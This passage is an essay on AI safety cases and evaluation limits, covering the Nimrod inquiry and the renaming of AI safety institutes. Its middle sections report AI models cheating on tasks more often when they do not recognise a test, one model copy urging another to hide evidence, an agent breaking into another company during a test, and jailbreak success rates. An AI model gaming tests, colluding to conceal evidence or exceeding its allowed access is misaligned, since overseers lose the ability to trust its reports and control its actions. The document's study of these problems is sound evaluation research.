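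Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs, but this too needed too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would again take far too much testing. The same caution applies to multiplying the failure rates of two AI safeguards, since one disguised request may get past both.

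Their argument is about statistics, so it doesn't rule out proofs like the one about the hospital pump. But no feasible amount of testing could show that the pump's model of the patient was wrong less than once in a billion hours.

### Attackers and recognised tests

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to an attacker, because he doesn't pick his messages at random from last year's mail. He can also keep trying. OpenAI's automated attacker used hidden instructions to try to redirect Astra and failed in 99.79% of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, tested 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios. The two sets of attacks differ, so the repeated attempts don't explain the whole gap.

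The UK government has reported that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time needed to find a general method had increased from minutes to hours. The claim about documents in the assistant's safety case therefore rests on a proof about the gateway.

Tests can also mislead without an attacker if the model recognises them. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, call this "a real challenge for interpreting and trusting evaluation results". They compared six models' decisions in tests and in real use, at comparable points where an agent on a long task met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often expressed wrong ideas about what a test was for.

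Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for instance, might bypass a restriction it would have obeyed in real work. Hsu and Arnesen therefore had evidence that tests can make a model look less safe than it is, though people usually worry about the opposite error.

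There is also some evidence of the more worrying error. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one environment, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line revealed what the test was measuring.

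Suppose the assistant recognises half of its 3,000 test messages and is careful with those only because they are tests. Then only 1,500 of the results are evidence about ordinary work, and the limit doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, the manager has learned nothing about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tested Astra before its release, found mentions of being tested in 50.6% of the model's samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. The share of recognised tests may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

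METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded from its work on an earlier OpenAI model that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning makes sense when there are other signs of concealment, and METR had some, including attempts by one copy of a model to get another to hide evidence. It would be useless as a general rule, because both good and bad results would then count against a system.

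Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces OpenAI's finding that the version of Astra released in November showed more signs of recognising tests than the September version did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and adds evidence from monitoring during training and use and from audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

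More simply, the manager could have the assistant spend its first two months writing drafts for employees to check before sending. A random sample of 3,000 drafts would give her the same 3/n limit from real customers' messages, with nothing artificial for the model to detect. The limit would still hold when the assistant sends mail by itself only if the assistant behaves the same way without employees checking.

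### Safety cases for AI in 2025 and 2026

Janků and colleagues described the use of safety cases for AI as "only in its infancy". Developers and governments have since produced several, mostly about severe harms. Google DeepMind, which critics accuse of making the word "safe" meaningless, announced in September 2025 that it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its thresholds for dangerous abilities. It planned to do the same before some large internal deployments.

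In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a trial report that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low, though not quite negligible. It followed this with a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR reviewed the first report and agreed with its conclusion but not with every argument. Publishing the argument is useful because outsiders who see only the words "very low" have nothing specific to dispute. Someone must also judge whether a very low risk is low enough.

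Researchers at AISI have concentrated on templates for safety cases. Their "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" (2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might falsify its results. The developer would train the system by having copies of it debate each other before a judge. The sketch has four main claims: the system has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest once deployed, and the company can tolerate some errors. In the fourth claim, the company accepts some risk, as a manager does by signing off on a system. Nobody yet has strong evidence for the second claim, so the sketch mainly identifies research to do.

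OpenAI's document on Astra contains plenty of evidence but relies on comparison with the previous model. The company acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning has become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but says it was confident in releasing Astra because tests showed it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments used in safety cases, including arguments that a system is no worse than a baseline. Such an argument establishes that a system is safe enough only if the baseline was, which is doubtful for OpenAI's earlier models after the Hugging Face break-in.

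Most of these arguments need measurements, and evaluators haven't settled how to make them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on a Seoul meeting of a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network has finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers matters such as choosing tests and making results comparable. Three members also published papers on open questions.

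Singapore's institute asked how to test a whole AI system, not only the model inside it, including how to build realistic environments and representative datasets. Without those, the 3/n rule doesn't apply. Canada's institute asked what evaluators should disclose. It favours as much openness as possible but would withhold information such as jailbreak methods and data about biological weapons, so some readers of a safety case won't be able to check all of it. France's institute asked what to test first when time, computing power and expertise are short. It recommends finding out which results would change someone's decision. For the manager, that might mean testing replies about orders before jokes.

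### The Nimrod objection

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft only about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger from fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct.

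Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the document as a formality. They left more than 40% of the hazards open, and BAE Systems didn't make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, also failed to do its job properly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format is partly at fault. In "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook contrary evidence. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*, and she points out that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

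Supporters reply that requiring the writer to list defeaters, or ways each claim could fail, builds Leveson's search for dangers into the document. This helps, but a vendor who wants the sale can list weak defeaters and answer them all. Outside review helps more, as METR's disagreements with Anthropic suggest, though QinetiQ's failure shows that hiring an independent reviewer isn't enough. Leveson's search also ends with somebody deciding whether the remaining dangers are tolerable, and a written argument at least records who decided and why.

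Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that people would think about what could go wrong. The manager could give the vendor's argument that the assistant is safe to the clerk who files the contracts, who knows which customers have similar names, and offer the clerk a day off for every defeater the vendor missed.

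## What is gained and lost when "security" replaces "safety" in a name

Haddon-Cave hoped that the name "risk case" would change what engineers thought about while they wrote one. In 2025, governments removed "safety" from the names of the British and American institutes that test AI models and of the international network they belong to. Britain replaced it with "security". A name serves a different purpose from a requirement, so the reasons for keeping "safe" out of a contract may not apply to a name.

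### A requirement and a name

A requirement must let someone decide whether a system passes, whereas the name of an institute or field tells people which problems belong there. "Healthy" would be a useless requirement for a hospital building, but "health" is not too vague for the name of a ministry. If the government renamed the ministry of health the ministry of infection, people with back pain would wonder who was responsible for them, and funding for back research might disappear without anyone having decided to cut it.

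Suppose the email assistant promises later delivery dates to customers with foreign names. The office manager can write a precise requirement that changing only the customer's name must never change the date. A tester would check it by comparing pairs of runs, as with the rule that a stranger's text must not change who receives mail. But the manager has to suspect the problem first, and it helps if a good test already exists. An institute whose work includes bias might publish one.

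Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar point about academic fields, whose boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians consult as experts. A badly placed boundary can be worse than a vague one because it can leave out people who know about a serious harm.

### A field defined by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety to include every project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and they expect many AI safety researchers to agree with this definition when asked. But they distinguish the concept people believe they are using from the one they actually apply when deciding what counts as AI safety. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that it was particularly concerned with risks to human existence. Research on bias, misinformation and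 privacy fits the broad definition, yet people in the field often treat it as marginal.

Much of the evidence for this gap consists of other definitions and mission statements, which show how people describe the field but only indirectly how they apply the word. Records of which projects received safety grants would have been more convincing.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject two narrower definitions. One confines AI safety to catastrophes that future systems might cause. Most technical work, however, consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods don't depend on the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them. Under this definition, if two teams did similar experiments, only the team that connected its results to future systems could call its work AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think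 this favours researchers who already worry about catastrophes. They also warn that a company could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

Other writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, as well as proposals to license the largest models. Neither can be done with engineering methods, but both aim to reduce harm.

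This is compatible with Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that developers use "safety" as engineers do. Philosophers and lawyers can belong to the field, but anyone who claims that a particular system is safe still has to specify the use, the hazards and the tolerable risk.

### Whether so broad a field has a focus

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that their definition of AI safety still describes a distinct subject, even though it covers both insulting chatbots and human extinction. It excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on ways AI could help people flourish. It also excludes work that values transparency for its own sake rather than as a means of preventing harm.

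The definition also doesn't require equal attention to every harm. Projects would be prioritized by how much harm they could prevent, so research on catastrophes would come first if it could prevent the most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it often couldn't, but their definition doesn't depend on that suspicion.

This reply supports the broad definition better than it helps people apply it. Suppose one project would spare 1,000 job applicants from unfair rejection and another would slightly reduce the chance that a disaster kills a million people. To compare them, someone has to estimate that chance. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, doubts that societies will ever agree on the probability of extinction. Researchers who accept the broad definition could also gradually shift their focus to whatever harm is easiest to measure.

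Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that any other way of setting priorities would probably reduce harm less. That is too strong, because specialising has advantages. An institute can have a narrow remit within a broad field if other organisations cover the rest, just as a hospital's heart unit can leave broken legs to others.

Some people defend a narrow focus on extinction because it attracts attention and money. Kasirzadeh accepts that focus has value, but thinks it does damage when it displaces other research or makes the public distrust AI regulation. She expects that visibly improving present systems will build support for work on distant risks. Her argument is plausible, though she gives no figures for how much research has been displaced.

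Psychologists use "concept creep" to mean the gradual widening of words about harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children, but people now also use it for adults who shun a colleague. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies the term to writing about AI, where "safety" has spread beyond the engineers' meaning to new kinds of harm, such as injustice and extinction, and to milder ones, such as anxiety. People who want to reserve "AI safety" for extinction are therefore also using a stretched meaning. The paper takes no side on whether the broad meaning is better.

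Fearnley and Habli cite the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who objected after the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, that its declaration had stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun". But they also see an advantage in this breadth, because when "safe" could refer to so many harms, the writer of a safety case has to say which ones it covers and why they matter. That would help the office manager, since a vendor who had to list the harms could no longer call the assistant safe after testing only for abusive language.

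### What AI safety papers study

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers selected from almost 2,800 candidates. The candidates came from a search of two large databases, completed on 1 November 2023, and from following references in 11 influential papers.

The most common subject was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on blurred pictures or learns from wrongly labelled ones. A lack of monitoring (which includes not understanding how a model works) and systems built to the wrong specification were the next most common. Deliberate attacks ranked sixth of eight categories, so naming the field after security alone would misdescribe most of these papers. The smallest category, undesirable behaviour, included the few papers on extinction.

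According to Kasirzadeh, about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy. Only about a tenth presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing the algorithms. Those that researchers did test frequently lacked such guarantees. So in 2023, few AI safety researchers were producing the verifiable properties that critics of the word "safe" want to replace it with.

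The search terms affect these results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which favours papers on noisy data and could miss a paper on bias that used only the word "fair". They concentrated on peer-reviewed work and left out the online forums where people often discuss extinction. The review shows that much published AI safety research concerns ordinary engineering problems, but not how the whole field divides its time.

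A later comparison, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), covers some of the missing work. It compares 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, all collected by July 2025. The ethics papers concentrated on discrimination, and the safety papers on faulty specifications and design choices. Both sets raised concerns about models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and, increasingly, misuse.

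Summaries of safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers' summaries have changed to resemble the others. Researchers may be taking up each other's concerns, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also be making everyone's prose sound the same. They took some of their safety papers from the UK AI Security Institute, so they still counted it as part of the safety field after its name changed.

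### A harm that nobody notices

Some critics never believed that the word "safety" protected people. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that in ordinary speech a system is safe when nothing unexpected or undesirable *visibly* happens. He gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with her sex or race. The software may have passed its tests, and no one has hacked it. Unless the software explains its decision, she has no evidence for a complaint, and the employer can go on calling it safe.

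Deepak P. wants more openness than governments were asking for. A 2023 US presidential order required developers to share safety results with the government, but not with the public. He distinguishes three things that developers could disclose: the program and its training data, the goals it pursues, and the reasons for each decision.

The word "safety" is probably not the main problem, because it already covers harms that go unnoticed. Building inspectors count checking for asbestos as safety work, even though asbestos can damage people's lungs for decades before anyone notices. But the job applicant's case does show that relying on complaints is risky. A tester who sent the system pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name might find the bias before anyone complained. The word "security" would help the applicant even less than "safety", because it suggests looking for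 an attacker, and her case has none.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

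Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes an institute focused on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announces a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, Kyle said its work "won't change".

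Both statements can be true only if the institute hadn't been focusing on bias before. Officially, bias was part of its job. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promised it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2024 government document that includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. But when the name changed, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

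If Hogarth was right, the institute had been in the position that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, officially defining safety broadly but working from a narrower definition in practice. The new name described the work it was already doing. In that case, Britain mainly lost a promise of broader research rather than the research itself, though critics could have held the institute to that promise.

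Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the parliamentary committee on science and technology. He wrote that other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, were dealing with bias. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility.

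The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had feared otherwise. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, warned that the institute would study only harms with a clear perpetrator. The center compared this to ignoring an aeroplane's safety and worrying only about who was flying it.

The institute's later work suggests this fear was mistaken. Its researchers wrote the safety case sketch about an AI system that might falsify its own research, a danger that involves no human attacker. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra recorded what the model did to targets outside the exercise, as well as how a criminal might use it. Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change therefore holds up well for dangers that come from the model.

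Evaluation work also still addresses some concerns about unequal treatment. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluators should test models in different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others. Such tests could benefit a Kiswahili speaker even though the institute no longer lists bias as a focus, but they wouldn't reveal whether an employer's system rejects women.

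### Standards and innovation in America

America renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security" or another word for protection. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre will be industry's main government contact for testing. It will make voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hidden weaknesses in the AI systems of America's adversaries.

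Other tasks have little to do with preventing harm. The centre must defend American interests against burdensome foreign regulation and help secure "US dominance" of international AI standards. The old institute had said its purpose was to advance understanding of the risks from advanced AI and help mitigate them. Its successor has to find dangers in American products and also help those products succeed abroad, and these aims will sometimes conflict. This is a larger change than the one in Britain.

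Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

People who want checkable claims should like the word "demonstrable", but which risks count as demonstrable depends on which ones people have looked for. In June 2025, many officials would have called it speculative that an AI agent might break into another company during a test, but by the following summer it had happened. The American centre can add this risk to its list because the list is introduced by "such as", but an institute that waits for a demonstration may first see the risk in an accident.

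MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the old institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. The group attributed this to support from both parties, industry and the public.

### A network for measurement

By December 2025, two prominent members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes no longer had "safety" in their names. At a meeting in San Diego, the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement", "evaluation" and "science". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the change as a way to keep the science of evaluation up to date with the technology.

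"Measurement" names an activity that people can agree on even when they disagree about which harms matter. An American official worried about Chinese software and a Kenyan official worried about weak safeguards in Kiswahili can both use a better method for estimating failure rates. This makes it a good name for a group of governments with different priorities. That shared interest may also explain why the network kept producing guidance after its members' politics diverged.

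People can measure almost anything, so the network's name doesn't help evaluators choose what to measure. After the San Diego meeting, the UK AI Security Institute reported that participants hadn't settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. If the network had kept "safety" in its name, it could hardly have treated the connection with harm as optional.

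### The gains that supporters claim

The UK government presented focus as the main gain, saying that the institute's purpose would be "clearer than ever". An institute with limited staff has to choose what to study, and nerve agents and unfair hiring require different expertise. Kyle added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He cited no survey to support this, although many people would probably prioritize biological weapons over biased chatbots.

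The government also emphasised access to expertise in the intelligence and defence agencies, including secret knowledge. An evaluator checking whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon may need a specialist who can't publish the answer. The government publicly announced that the institute "will also partner" with the defence ministry's science laboratory, but Kyle described an existing collaboration in his letter. The new team with the Home Office is better evidence of a gain, though the government could have created it without changing the name.

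*Political support* may have mattered most in America. The Center for AI Policy observed that some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, head of the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried that people would see AI safety as a form of censorship, and pointed out that it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. A politician who dislikes content rules can still vote for protection against nuclear terrorism. The old institute was facing possible staff cuts in early 2025, so a new name may have helped it survive, though this can't be tested.

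### The losses that critics claim

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the UK's AI Security Institute would no longer cover bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such harms could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address them elsewhere.

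Kyle's letter named such a plan, but it funds solutions to bias, which is not the same as having an institute test the leading models for it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to dividing the work at all. They argue that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, because the same technical faults often cause both kinds of harm. A government has more reason than a company to divide the work between departments, but the departments still have to share what they learn.

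The fear of secrecy has some basis. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told The Independent that security and transparency reinforce each other. He worried that the government would leave decisions about training data to powerful internet companies instead of examining them in public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working jailbreak may help criminals, but reporting that a hiring system rejects women doesn't help anyone do harm. An institute that works mostly on subjects it can't discuss may get into the habit of withholding results it could safely publish. However, Deepak P.'s example of the presidential order shows that "safety" didn't guarantee publication either.

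Some critics also fear that governments will put the state's interests ahead of the public's. The Center for AI Policy connected the British change with a wider tendency to treat technology as national power, and the American statement about dominance supports that reading. These interests often coincide, as when an attack on the electricity grid harms both the state and the public, but they differ when a government department uses a biased system to decide who gets benefits. The people harmed by that system can't expect much help from a body whose job is to protect the state from its enemies.

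Sestito doubted that the new names would make much difference to regulation, because he thought governments' efforts so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Work against AI-generated images of child abuse fits under either "safety" or "security", and Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne noted that it appeared to be continuing in Britain.

### Anquan, sécurité and the Paris Call

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese newspaper could have reported the British change without changing the institute's name. Its readers could still have learned that the institute's remit had narrowed. The British government narrowed it by announcing that it excluded bias, and that announcement is easy to translate into Chinese.

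The Center for AI Policy says that English is one of the few languages to distinguish "safety" from "security". French does so only some of the time. In November 2026, talks hosted by President Emmanuel Macron produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration on the most advanced models. The title of the French version, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses only the noun *sécurité*, but the text calls for AI that is both *sûre* and *sécurisée*, where the English has "safe" and "secure".

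The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The signatories promise to work on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. They give the renamed measurement network a role in making test results comparable, and they agree to publish their evaluation findings unless these are sensitive. They don't mention bias or discrimination, although "safety" is back in the title.
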